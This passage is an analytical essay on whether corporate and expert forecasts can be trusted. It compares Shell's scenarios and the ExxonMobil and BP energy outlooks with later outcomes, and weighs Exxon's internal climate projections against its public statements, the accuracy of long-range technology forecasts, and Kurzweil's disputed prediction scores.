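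Even in the 2016 supplement, oil, gas and other hydrocarbons supplied 20 to 25% of the world's energy after emissions reached net zero, with plants and carbon capture removing the remaining emissions. Shell's planners had technical reasons for this, since long-distance transport and the chemical industry are hard to run without hydrocarbons. But Andersson's argument also applies here in a new form, because the planners had found a way to meet the climate goal that kept a place for oil companies.

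Shell has published some of these scenarios close to important announcements for investors. In 2018, it published both Sky and an *Energy Transition Report*, which argued that its business could withstand changes in the energy system up to 2030. In 2021, it published Sky 1.5 and put its transition strategy to an advisory vote of shareholders, and in February of that year its chief executive presented a plan to reach net zero. The timing doesn't prove that Shell published the scenarios to help sell its strategy, since pressure over climate change could have prompted both.

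The wording of the 2018 report is better evidence of a connection. Shell expected to halve its net carbon footprint by 2050 "in step with society's progress" towards the Paris goals. The target therefore depended on the world following a path similar to Sky, which Shell didn't claim was likely.

### Can Shell be held to a scenario?

In a video on Shell's website, the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt says that scenario planning is really about the decisions people make now, not about the future. Recent editions of Shell's scenarios also carry a notice that they are not the company's strategy or business plan. A scenario presented this way can't be wrong, because Shell never said it would happen.

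But Shell takes credit when events resemble its scenarios. In the anniversary booklet, it claims that they helped it anticipate the oil shock of 1979 and the collapse of the Soviet Union. A scenario book from June 1978 did mention a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia, but Jefferson remembers the team's leaders paying too little attention to the danger. Shell also claims that an update called *Signals & Signposts* highlighted conditions that made the Arab revolts of early 2011 more likely. The booklet dates the update to late 2010 on one page and to 2011 on another, so readers can't tell whether it came out before the revolts.

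A company that counts its successes should count its failures too, and some parts of a scenario can fail. If the outcome falls outside the range of the scenarios, as the oil price did in 1973, they didn't prepare readers for it. Some of the scenario books also contain ordinary forecasts. In January 1976 Shell's planners wrote that nuclear power "is expected to approach 50% of electricity generation by 1990", although they added a case in which it disappointed. Nuclear power's share of world electricity generation in 1990 was about 17%.

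An assumption shared by every scenario in a set is also a forecast in practice, because readers get no alternative to it. Shell's 2008 scenarios, Scramble and Blueprints, both assumed what Shell called three hard truths: demand for energy was surging, supply would struggle to keep up, and climate change was a pressing reality. The claim about supply was the weakest. Within a few years American companies were producing large amounts of gas from shale. Wilkinson and Kupers list this boom among the events that didn't fit Shell's energy model.

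In 2008 Shell also dropped its usual neutrality. Its chief executive, Jeroen van der Veer, announced that Blueprints would lead to a more sustainable world, and the decision to do so was controversial inside the company. Renewable power grew quickly in Blueprints, but in March 2009 the *Guardian* reported, in a headline that Jefferson quotes, that Shell was dropping wind, solar and hydro power in favour of biofuels. Jefferson blames a shortage of attractive projects, and Shell could fairly reply that wind farms can be built without oil companies. Still, its support for Blueprints had proved a poor guide to its own investments within about a year.

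## Did oil companies' energy outlooks err in their own favour?

Shell presents its scenarios as stories, but ExxonMobil calls its annual outlook "our most likely view of the world in 2050". BP made a similar claim for its outlooks in the 2010s. Both companies published forecasts for specific years, some of which are now close enough to check. Their forecasts for wind and solar power were far too low. This error suited companies selling oil and gas, but government forecasters with no oil to sell also made it.

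### How forecasters build an outlook

An outlook starts with population and income. In its first public edition, BP (2011) expected the world to gain 1.4 billion people and double its real income between 2010 and 2030. Richer people use more energy, but each dollar of output needs less of it as machines improve and economies shift from industry to services. BP expected energy demand to rise by 39%, which means that energy per unit of income would fall by about 30%:

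energy demand = income × energy per unit of income

1.39 ≈ 2.00 × 0.70

The forecasters then divide demand by place, use and fuel. For its 2005 outlook, ExxonMobil studied nearly 100 countries and 15 to 20 groups of countries, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. AZoCleantech's *ExxonMobil Releases New Outlook for Energy* describes a later edition that covered 15 kinds of demand and 20 types of fuel. For each use, the forecasters decide how fuels will compete, for example how many new power stations will burn gas and how many cars will run on electricity.

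Population is fairly easy to project twenty years ahead, but the other inputs to an energy forecast depend more on judgement. BP calculated that if incomes grew about one percentage point a year more slowly, energy demand in 2030 would be 13% lower. It also had to guess what governments would do, and calculated that tougher climate policies than it expected would raise renewable energy in 2030 by 33% and cut demand for oil and other liquid fuels by about 5%.

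The cost a forecaster assumes for solar power fifteen years ahead also largely determines how much of it they expect people to build. ExxonMobil (2010) compared the cost of electricity from American power stations opening in 2025, first with no price on carbon dioxide and then with a price of $60 a ton.

The growth rate of a new energy source has the largest effect on a forecast. A source that grows by 11% a year becomes about 14 times as large in 25 years, while one that grows by 20% a year becomes 95 times as large. In 2005, ExxonMobil assumed growth of about 11% a year for wind and solar.

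### Projections and outcomes

Oil Change International and Greenpeace, two groups that campaign against the industry, collected the companies' forecasting errors in a 2017 report. *Don’t Believe the Oil Companies’ Phoney Forecasts* (Muttitt, 2017) summarises their case. In 2005, ExxonMobil projected that wind and solar would supply 1% of the world's energy by 2030, but the two sources reached that share in 2012.

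ExxonMobil's *Tomorrow's Energy* (2006), which sets out the company's 2005 outlook, projected that wind and solar would provide "only 1%" of total energy by 2030. They reached that share more than a decade early, though the exact date depends on how you count. In 2012 they produced about 630 terawatt-hours of electricity, which was about 0.4% of the world's energy if you count only the electricity, or 1.1% if you count the fuel that power stations would have burned to make it, as BP did at the time. If you count only the electricity, they passed 1% in about 2017.

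| Outlook | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil, 2005 | Wind and solar supply 1% of world energy by 2030 | Reached in 2012 or about 2017 |
| ExxonMobil, 2005 | Oil use grows 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2030 | About 1.2% a year up to 2025 |
| BP, 2011 | Renewables other than hydropower supply 10% of electricity by 2030 | Reached in 2019 |
| BP, 2011 | Demand for oil and other liquid fuels passes 102 million barrels a day by 2030 | About 103 million in 2024 |

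ExxonMobil forecast the larger quantities well. World energy demand has stayed within about 5% of the path the company projected in 2005. Its big error was on solar power, which was then too small to affect the total, but that error would have mattered most to someone who wanted to know whether solar had a future.

The campaigners' charge against BP is harder to check. Muttitt and Banks (2015), in *BP Out of Touch on Climate and Clean Energy Technology*, wrote that every BP outlook since 2011 had forecast an immediate drop in the growth of renewables, from 15–20% a year to below 10%. In 2011 BP did forecast average growth of 8.2% a year to 2030, including biofuels, which would make renewables 4.8 times as large in twenty years. If they had kept growing at 15%, they would have reached that size in about eleven years and then had to stop growing. BP must therefore have expected growth to slow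 well before 2021, but the average doesn't show whether it expected an immediate drop. That part of the charge relies on the campaigners' graphs of BP's figures.

Later editions of BP's outlook support the broader complaint. The climate news site Carbon Brief (2018) found that BP had raised its projection for wind and solar in 2035 by about a quarter in one year. BP's 2018 figure for solar power in 2035 was more than 150% higher than its 2015 figure, according to Physics World's *How do oil companies see the energy future?* Muttitt (2017), in *BP's Energy Outlook*, credits BP with being more open about its revisions than most forecasters, but points out that over seven outlooks it consistently had to raise its forecasts for renewables and lower those for gas. One upward revision may be bad luck, but after several in a row a forecaster should expect another and allow for it in advance.

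BP also made errors that didn't favour its own industry. It expected the world's use of liquid fuels to reach 102 million barrels a day in 2030, but it did so about six years earlier. BP expected production growth outside OPEC to come mainly from biofuels, Canadian oil sands, Brazil's deep waters and the former Soviet Union, and did not list American shale oil among the main sources. It also expected OPEC's share of world production to rise from 40% to 46% by 2030. By 2018 shale had pushed American oil production above its 1970 record (Jendrischik, 2026, *Peak Oil*), and OPEC's share has since fallen.

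BP underestimated shale oil as well as solar power, which is odd if it underestimated solar because solar was a rival. BP also had its own solar-panel business when it published the 2011 outlook. Its forecasters may instead have been slow to believe in any fast-growing new technology.

### Forecasters with no oil to sell

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly oil-importing governments, made an even larger error on solar power. In 2010 it expected the world to have about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level in early 2015 and had more than ten times as much by 2024.

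The US Energy Information Administration, a government statistics agency, did no better on wind. In 2018 it projected that American wind capacity would grow by 20 gigawatts between 2020 and 2050, according to Physics World. The country added more than that in 2021 and 2022 alone.

Both agencies have a partial excuse. They mostly publish projections that hold government policy fixed or count only policies that governments have announced. The American agency assumed that tax credits for wind power would expire in the early 2020s, as the law then required, but Congress later extended them. BP has less of an excuse, because it said in 2011 that its outlook was its own judgement of the likely path, including changes in policy, rather than a "business as usual" extrapolation.

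The IEA isn't a perfectly neutral comparison either. According to Chatham House, the United States promoted its creation in 1974 to weaken OPEC and frighten importing countries into buying less oil. The agency therefore has its own reason to forecast rising demand. Other forecasters tend to follow the IEA, and ExxonMobil used its data in 2005, so the companies could share its errors even if selling oil had no effect on their forecasts.

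*Off Track*, a 2018 report by Muttitt, accused the IEA of guiding decisions towards fossil fuels. The IEA may deserve the criticism, but the report weakens the case against the oil companies. The IEA sells no oil, so if it can make the same error, the error alone doesn't show that an interest in selling oil caused it.

Comparing forecasts made at about the same time helps show how much of the companies' error remains. Shares of electricity are the best figures for this because they avoid the problem of how to count wind and solar as fuel.

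| Forecaster, 2017–2018 | Renewables' share of world electricity in 2040 |
|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | About 30% |
| IEA, main scenario | 40% |
| BP | About 45% |

BP was no more pessimistic than the IEA on this comparison, while ExxonMobil's forecast was about ten percentage points lower than the IEA's. Renewables, including hydropower, reached about 30% of world electricity in 2023, seventeen years ahead of ExxonMobil's date. ExxonMobil's interests might explain the ten points of its error that the IEA did not share, but so might cautious engineers or a view that governments would not keep supporting wind and solar. One pair of editions is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

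The gap between the two oil companies' forecasts matched their investments, since BP was returning to solar power at the time. But a company that believes in solar power will both forecast more of it and invest in it, so the match doesn't show whether the forecast or the investment came first.

Optimistic forecasts for electric cars can be badly wrong too. Muttitt and Banks rightly criticised BP for predicting in 2014 that electric vehicles would make up only 7% of sales in 2035, since they made up more than 20% of the world market by 2024. But they contrasted BP's forecast with one from Bloomberg that electric vehicles would make up 6–9% of all cars on American roads by 2020, when the actual share was below 1%.

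BP made its error harder to notice by testing only a narrow range of growth in electric cars. In 2017 its chief economist, Spencer Dale, said that even very rapid growth would not change oil demand much. According to Muttitt, the rapid cases Dale had in mind assumed that electric cars would make up no more than 10% or 15% of the world's cars.

### BP changes its strategy

BP is a rare case in which we can check whether a company's forecasts change when its interests do. In August 2020 it announced that it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030 and invest heavily in low-carbon energy. It reduced the planned cut to 25% in February 2023, and in February 2025 it shifted its strategy back towards oil and gas. Dale was chief economist throughout, so new leadership in the economics team can't explain the changes in BP's outlooks.

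| BP outlook | What BP was planning | Oil demand in the outlook |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Mainly oil and gas | Peaks in the 2030s |
| September 2020 | A 40% cut in production | Never clearly passes its 2019 level, even with business as usual |
| July 2024 | A smaller cut | Peaks in 2025; 76.8 million barrels a day in 2050 |
| September 2025 | More oil and gas | Peaks in 2030 at 103.4 million barrels a day |

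In January 2018 Dale and Bassam Fattouh, an Oxford energy economist, wrote that the focus on peak oil "seems misplaced", and that there was little reason to expect demand to fall sharply after the peak. The World Economic Forum's *World has already passed ‘peak oil’, BP figures reveal* (2020) contrasts this with BP's 2020 outlook, which included scenarios where demand fell by at least 10% by 2030 and by as much as 50% by 2040.

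In 2020, BP lowered its forecast of oil demand more than its peers did. The pandemic had just cut oil use everywhere, so every forecaster had a reason to lower its figures, but OPEC still expected demand to grow until about 2040, and the IEA's main scenario had it levelling off in the 2030s. BP's revision moved its forecast towards its new strategy and made it less accurate, as demand passed its 2019 level in 2023.

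That is the best evidence in BP's record that strategy and forecast were connected. It doesn't show that managers asked for a different forecast, because they may have changed the strategy when they already expected oil demand to fall. In that case, the forecast shaped the company's interests. BP also spent more money on its low-carbon plan than it would have needed to if it only wanted to look green. Norman (2026) reports in *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn* that the company is still writing down assets after abandoning the plan.

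BP's return to oil is weaker evidence. BNN Bloomberg's *BP postpones oil demand peak prediction to 2030 from 2025* (2025) reports the five-year delay in the forecast peak, which came seven months after BP changed its strategy. But BP had already raised its 2050 figures for oil and gas in the previous edition of its outlook, as Argus Media's *BP's scenarios see more room for oil and gas to 2050* (2024) shows. BP attributed the 2025 change to slower gains in global energy efficiency. If the slower pace continued to the end of the decade, it could add 6 million barrels a day to oil demand in 2035, according to Argus Media's *Weak energy efficiency could add 6mn b/d by 2035* (2025).

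Other forecasters revised their outlooks in the same direction. Argus Media's *TotalEnergies pushes peak oil demand back by a decade* (2025) reports that TotalEnergies moved its forecast of peak oil demand from 2030 to 2040 and raised its forecast of 2050 demand from 93 to 98 million barrels a day. TotalEnergies had not reversed its strategy as BP had, yet it moved its forecast of the peak twice as far. This suggests that BP would have published much the same revision in 2025 under its old strategy, unless falling support for climate policy was affecting every oil company's judgement at once.

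In 2025 BP also replaced its Net Zero scenario with a less demanding one called Below 2°. The change suited BP, which was expanding its oil business, but the Net Zero scenario had also become less likely. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, subtitled its 2026 comparison of energy outlooks "How the World Lost the Goal of 1.5°C".

### The latest outlooks

The current forecasts differ widely, as these figures for world oil demand in millions of barrels a day show.

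| Forecaster | Published | Demand in 2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC | June 2026 | 113.3 | Rises to 124.1 by 2050 |
| Rystad Energy | September 2026 | 107.5 | Falls to 88 by 2050 |
| TotalEnergies | November 2025 | 107 | Peaks at 108 in 2040; 98 by 2050 |
| BP, Current Trajectory | September 2025 | 103.4 | Falls |
| IEA, announced policies | November 2025 | About 102 | Falls slowly |
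| ExxonMobil | February 2026 | Above 100 | Stays above 100 to 2050 |

The figures for ExxonMobil come from DieselNet's *ExxonMobil releases Global Outlook through 2050* (2026). Those for Rystad, a consultancy that sells research to the energy industry, come from Rystad Energy's *Oil demand outlook* (2026). Jendrischik reports that the IEA also published a scenario in which governments adopt no new policies and oil demand grows to 113 million barrels a day by 2050. The IEA's own figures therefore range from slow decline to steady growth, depending on the baseline it assumes.

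Oil companies don't always forecast the least change. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that carbon emissions fall by 29% by 2050 in the reference cases of ExxonMobil, TotalEnergies and the Norwegian oil company Equinor, but stay roughly level in the IEA's no-new-policies path. This is only partial evidence against bias in the companies' own favour, because emissions can fall a long way if the world burns less coal, and these companies sell oil and gas.

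In *Introduction and insights from historic energy trends* (2026), ExxonMobil responds to its critics by claiming that recent trends "validate our 2015 Outlook" and denying that it is advocating the future it hopes for. Its evidence is a comparison of total energy use by source. Wind and solar still supply only about 3% of the world's energy, measured by the electricity they generate, so a forecast that missed half of their growth would look almost perfect in this comparison. Chief executive Darren Woods, quoted by S&P Global, reasonably points out that people underestimate the size of the whole energy system.

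ExxonMobil says it uses the outlook to plan its investments. Dan Ammann, who runs its oil and gas production, told a conference that the company would keep expanding because demand would "not materially change" by 2050 (EnergyNow, 2025). As with AT&T's spending on the Picturephone, the plan to expand suggests that the company believes its own forecast.

ExxonMobil also uses its outlook to persuade. When Rex Tillerson was its president, he cited the forecast of less than 1% for wind and solar, then complained that the public and many policymakers didn't understand how much the petroleum industry delivers, according to Resilience's *ExxonMobil president sees long-term energy changes*. Muttitt says ExxonMobil's public relations department drove the decision to start publishing forecasts. It would take internal documents, like those that revealed Exxon's early climate projections, to show whether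 the company's planners privately expected more from wind and solar.

Outside pressure has made the outlooks more informative. After a shareholder resolution in 2017, ExxonMobil (2018) added an analysis of scenarios that limit warming to 2°C and tests of how demand would change if electric cars or renewables spread faster. Senator Whitehouse still criticised the main forecast in a speech, calling it odd to assume that renewables would grow by only 4.5% a year to 2040 (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2018).

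BP's defence of its outlook has changed as the outlook moved from a main case to two scenarios. In 2011 BP's chief executive, Bob Dudley, called the main case "a projection, not a proposition" and said it was what BP thought most likely to happen, the Oil & Gas Journal reported. By 2025 Dale was warning that the two scenarios were "not an attempt to predict the future", according to Egan (2025), but newspapers still reported a new date for peak oil.

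OPEC has the highest oil demand forecast and has raised its figure for 2050 three years in a row. Its reason, according to S&P Global's *OPEC hikes 2050 oil demand forecast again* (2026), is that governments increasingly put secure energy supplies ahead of a fast move away from fossil fuels. Two months later, the Chinese oil company Sinopec judged it very likely that China's oil use had peaked in 2025, Jendrischik reports. That judgement deserves extra weight because it goes against Sinopec's interests as a seller of oil products in China.

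OPEC's forecast for 2030, 113.3 million barrels a day, will be the easiest to test. In October 2026 OPEC expected demand to average 105.7 million this year, according to Enerdata's *OPEC sees global oil demand growth at 0.2 mb/d in 2026* (2026). To reach the 2030 figure, demand would have to grow by 1.9 million barrels a day each year, almost twice the average annual increase since the mid-1980s. Even this year's figure is in dispute. OPEC expects a rise of 0.2 million barrels a day despite the disruption to supplies from the Middle East, while in August the IEA expected a fall of 1.6 million, according to Gulf News' *Global oil demand expected to decline by 1.6 mb/d in 2026* (2026).

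## Do companies know more than they publish?

Outsiders can't compare ExxonMobil's energy outlooks with its internal forecasts, but many of its internal papers on global warming are public. In them, Exxon's scientists gave managers mostly accurate projections, using the kind of model that the company's chief executives later dismissed in public. Insiders have better information, but the evidence is mixed on whether they forecast better than outsiders.

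### Exxon's climate projections

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos in which Exxon's scientists had warned managers about global warming since 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how accurate the scientists had been. The paper covers 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications that the company's scientists wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014. Twelve of these documents, seven memos and five published papers, projected global temperature over time. They contained 16 projections because some gave separate figures for high and low emissions.

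Exxon's scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the 16 projections, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research. One of the 12 came from technology forecasting by Exxon's Corporate Planning Department in 1981 and appeared the next year in a confidential briefing that circulated widely among managers.

Supran and colleagues compared each projection's warming per decade with the warming measured from its publication up to 2019. They called the two consistent if the difference was within the margin of error. A projection can fail this test because it assumed the wrong emissions, even if its model of the climate was right. They therefore also compared how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

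warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Forcing is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre, and a doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7.

They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a projection of no warming. If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade, a projection of 0.15°C has a quarter of the error of a projection of zero, so it scores about 75%. The table compares Exxon's averages with those of 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007.

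| | Exxon | Academic and government |
|---|---|---|
| Projected warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Skill score | 67% (72% for its own models) | 69% |
| Stated uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |

Ten of Exxon's 16 projections were consistent with the measured warming, or 12 after adjusting for differences in emissions. The planning department's projection was narrowly inconsistent before that adjustment but had a skill score of 82%. The earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated the warming.

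Exxon's scientists did about as well as academics, which isn't surprising, since they worked with academics and borrowed some of their results. They had no secret science. Five of the twelve documents were published papers, so a climate scientist could have read much of what Exxon knew. But what the company told everyone else contradicted this work.

Lee Raymond, then Exxon's chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. Exxon's own 1982 projection put the difference in warming at 1.3°C. Between 1979 and 1985, the company's scientists also estimated when people would be able to tell human-caused warming from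 natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years, and in 1995 the United Nations' climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect. In a 2004 advertisement, ExxonMobil still said that scientific uncertainty limited what anyone could determine about the human role in climate change.

Exxon wrote in an internal memo from 1988 that its public affairs strategy was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. This memo is better evidence of intent than Raymond's and Tillerson's speeches, because the two men may have sincerely distrusted their scientists' models, and many years separate the speeches from the scientists' memos. The scientists had also reported some uncertainty, but their range excluded zero human-caused warming.

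In response to the study, ExxonMobil's spokesman said that people who talk about how "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The company can fairly point out that its scientists published in journals, but few investors or voters read those. Supran and Oreskes also have an interest in the dispute. Both have briefed lawyers in climate cases, and Oreskes was once a paid consultant to a law firm that has sued ExxonMobil. They disclose this and have published their data and code so that others can check the scores.

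Most of these papers are about a side effect of Exxon's products and reveal little about how its planners forecast the energy business. The exceptions are five studies from 1982 to 2005, in which company scientists estimated how much carbon the world could emit while limiting warming. Their estimates ranged from 251 to 716 billion tonnes between 2015 and 2100, compared with 442 to 651 billion in a recent estimate. If governments enforced such a limit, some of the industry's oil and gas would stay in the ground. Supran and colleagues know of no case in which ExxonMobil warned investors about this.

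### What Shell's planners left out

Shell also studied the problem privately. In a confidential 1988 report, *The Greenhouse Effect*, a Shell working group warned that it might be too late for effective action by the time warming was detectable. The report became public thirty years later. But in 1991 Shell gave a similar warning in a public film, *Climate of Concern*, so its private and published views were closer than Exxon's, at least at that time.

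Andersson found little on the subject in the scenario team's archive, and concludes in *Ghost in a Shell* that the planners didn't use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. From the 1970s they wrote about the environment mainly as a cause of public opposition to oil companies, and much less as something that oil was damaging. Andersson also found no support in the archive for the claim, popular in company histories, that the scenarios were mainly meant to make Shell sustainable.

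One department of a company can know something that its foresight unit never writes about. The published scenarios are then incomplete, though the planners may not have hidden anything.

### What Microsoft's executives saw coming

Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s are better evidence of what insiders know about their own technology. For a blog post on which people predict the future well, the programmer Dan Luu read several of them, including Nathan Myhrvold's "Road Kill on the Information Highway" (1993) and Bill Gates's "The Internet Tidal Wave" (1995). Microsoft's executives expected the web browser to become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and to matter more than any operating system unless Microsoft prevented it.

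Luu found this vision uncannily accurate, but couldn't score it the way he scored futurists' predictions because the executives gave no concrete timelines. He also didn't compare the memos with Microsoft's public statements, so the memos are evidence that insiders can predict technology far in advance, but not of how much Microsoft concealed. Microsoft had an ordinary commercial reason to keep the memos private, because they would have shown competitors how to threaten Windows. AI labs also keep some evidence of their progress private.

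Luu thinks the executives did well because they understood the technology in detail and had a lot of information. He noticed the same advantage after joining Google in 2013. Google's internal data should have made it obvious since at least 2010 that most successful applications would be designed for phones first, yet some start-ups were still building for the web first in 2016 and 2017.

Good information doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, however. Steve Ballmer, Gates's successor at Microsoft, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning significant market share. Luu counts this as a bad forecast by a well-informed insider. But Ballmer was speaking publicly about a rival's product, so he may have told his own managers something different.

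Luu chose the Microsoft memos because he remembered them as accurate, which he admits could bias the comparison. The way they became public could also bias it. They came out through the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which was largely about how the company had treated a rival browser. A memo predicting that browsers would threaten Windows was much more useful as evidence in that case than a memo dismissing the web would have been.

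Most internal forecasts that outsiders can read are available because lawyers or journalists exposed them. Suppose 100 companies keep internal forecasts, and 10 of them publish something that contradicts those forecasts. If lawyers and journalists expose the papers of 8 of these 10 companies, but only 2 of the other 90, readers will see a contradiction in 8 of the 10 exposed cases, even though the true rate is 1 in 10. Exxon's papers are good evidence about Exxon, but not about how common such behaviour is.

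### Are experts in business too optimistic?

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used two large Delphi surveys to study how optimism varies with expertise and employer. One was a German survey from 1993. The other, *Delphi Austria*, was a two-round survey of 1,127 people from research, business, public administration and user groups, which the Austrian Academy of Sciences finished in 1998. The Austrian participants assessed nearly 300 technical and organisational innovations that might matter over the next 15 years. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so Tichy could compare the answers of self-rated top experts with everyone else's.

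The more people thought they knew about a subject, the more optimistic they were. According to Tichy, this is because top experts are involved in their field and underestimate how hard it is to turn an invention into a product and get people to use it. Top experts who worked in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would happen, how novel it was, and whether their country could lead in commercializing it.

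These results fit the idea that people tend to work on technologies they believe in. But greater optimism is a bias only if it proves wrong, and the 15 years covered by the Austrian survey didn't end until 2013. When Tichy wrote, the business experts might still have turned out to be right, perhaps because they knew about unannounced products.

Tichy's remedy is to keep the specialists but also include experts with different levels of knowledge and different employers. A company that keeps its studies secret can't easily do this.

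### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

A study that compares forecasts with outcomes can avoid the problem with Tichy's data. The American consultancy BryceTech carried one out for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and published it as *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). The researchers extracted 769 forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents, including Gordon and Helmer's Delphi survey and Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*. They could establish the outcomes of 435.

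A forecast counted as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, 35% of the forecasts succeeded.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
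| Judging trends without numerical data | 37 | 41% |
| Computer and mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The poor result for experts is weak evidence about experts in general, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's survey. Many of the numerical trends concerned the growth of cities, which is easier to predict than the inventions in that survey.

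Mullins concludes that every method beat random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. This misreads the statistics on experts, who succeeded less than 21% of the time. The test showed only that the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

Mullins also reports that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this finding is unreliable. The researchers could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, which left 236 forecasts. The average therefore excludes far too optimistic forecasts, such as a prediction that something would be invented by 1985 when it still doesn't exist. The researchers also left out twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years, all of which were failures.

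None of the documents came from a company's foresight unit. The closest comparison is NASA, which was forecasting technology it helped to develop. Its forecasts succeeded 68% of the time in one document and 41% in another, both better than the overall rate. This is some evidence that insiders have an advantage, although NASA could also choose to build some of what it had forecast.

### Why Ray Kurzweil scores 86% or 7%

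The predictions of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil show how much an accuracy figure depends on who does the scoring. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total, while Luu gave him a score of 7%. Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions in the same book, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

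| Scorer | Predictions | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 from the 1999 book | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 from the 1999 book | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Luu | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | Correct as written | 7% |

Kurzweil and Luu scored different sets of predictions. Luu used a Wikipedia list because Peter Diamandis, who founded the training institute Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it to support the 86% figure. The list covered several of Kurzweil's books and included predictions for dates after 2009.

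Their rules also differed. Kurzweil counted predictions that were a year or two out as "essentially correct", while Luu counted near misses as wrong. Luu also required a technology to be in real use. Kurzweil predicted that robotic legs would allow paraplegic people to walk by the early 2000s, and Luu marked this wrong because at most a prototype existed. A scorer who accepted prototypes would have marked it right. Whether BT's claim of 80 to 90% accuracy is believable depends on the same choice of rule.

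Predictions that make several claims at once widen the gap further. Suppose each prediction contains three separate claims, each with a 70% chance of coming true. A scorer who marks every claim separately will get about 70%, while one who requires all three to be true will get about 34%.

Independent scorers don't remove the problem. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong had volunteers rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and he later did the same for 2019. Luu found that the 2019 results depend heavily on how the votes are combined. Adding up all the votes gives 12% "true", but averaging the votes for each prediction leaves only 3 of the 105 in that category.

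Kurzweil had a commercial reason to score himself generously. IEEE Spectrum notes that his businesses depended on people believing in his vision, and that Singularity University charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. But people can be generous to themselves even when they have nothing to sell. Kurzweil knew what he had meant by each prediction, so he may have sincerely read vague wording in the way that came true. Another futurist, writing with Hines in *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, reported a similar result, judging 66% of his own group's forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct.

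A percentage also doesn't show how difficult the predictions were. Most of the ones Luu marked correct were safe, for example that the economy would not collapse and that many people would have cochlear implants. The bold ones, such as nanotube computers by 2019, failed.

Nobody had set rules for judging Kurzweil's predictions when he made them, so neither 86% nor 7% is the true score. Comparing forecasters under one scorer's rules is more useful. By Luu's strict rule, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50% on nine predictions he made about software in 2004. Yegge mostly looked only five to ten years ahead, and Luu picked him because he remembered Yegge as accurate, so the comparison favours the insider. Yegge thought people had still marked him too generously.

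## Can a technology company's forecast make itself come true?

A technology company can often act on its forecasts, by spending its own money or by persuading suppliers, investors and governments to spend theirs. A forecast may then come true partly because people believed it. Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, had little power to make nanotube computers appear by 2019, so his prediction mainly tested what he knew. The best-known possible example of a forecast that helped to fulfill itself is Moore's law, which predicted that computer chips would hold ever more components. Ericsson and Cisco also had money and influence when they forecast 50 billion connected devices by 2020, but the world probably reached less than half that number.

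### How promises turn into requirements

In *Promising technology* (1993), Van Lente argued that people convert promises about a technology into requirements, and used the worldwide race to develop high-definition television as an example. Researchers call the study of such promises the sociology of expectations, and Van Lente later co-wrote an editorial on it, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown et al., 2006).

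Suppose a car maker announces that it will sell a car with a new kind of battery by 2032. Investors put money into the project, a chemical company builds a factory to supply it, and a rival starts its own project because it fears being late. The date has now become a deadline, so an engineer who doubts it has to explain why the company is behind schedule. Cancelling the project would also hurt the supplier and embarrass the executives who raised the money.

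*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter most before a product has a market, because investment has to continue even though nobody has yet shown that the product is useful. But a promise can attract plenty of money and still fail. The Expectations Network, which researchers in the field set up in 2002, observes that early hype often vastly exceeds what a technology eventually delivers.

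Whether a forecast can make itself come true depends largely on who has to act. A company that forecasts the opening of its own factory can build the factory. The British Post Office was in nearly this position when its planners set out to "invent" the future of its telephone monopoly.

Other forecasts come true only if many companies act together. A chip maker can't adopt a finer manufacturing process until other companies sell the machines and chemicals for it, and those companies don't want to be ready years before anyone will buy. If they all expect the process to arrive on the same date, each can invest with less risk. A forecast that depends on customers is harder to fulfil, as AT&T found with the Picturephone, because customers lose nothing by ignoring it.

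### Moore's law before anyone planned around it

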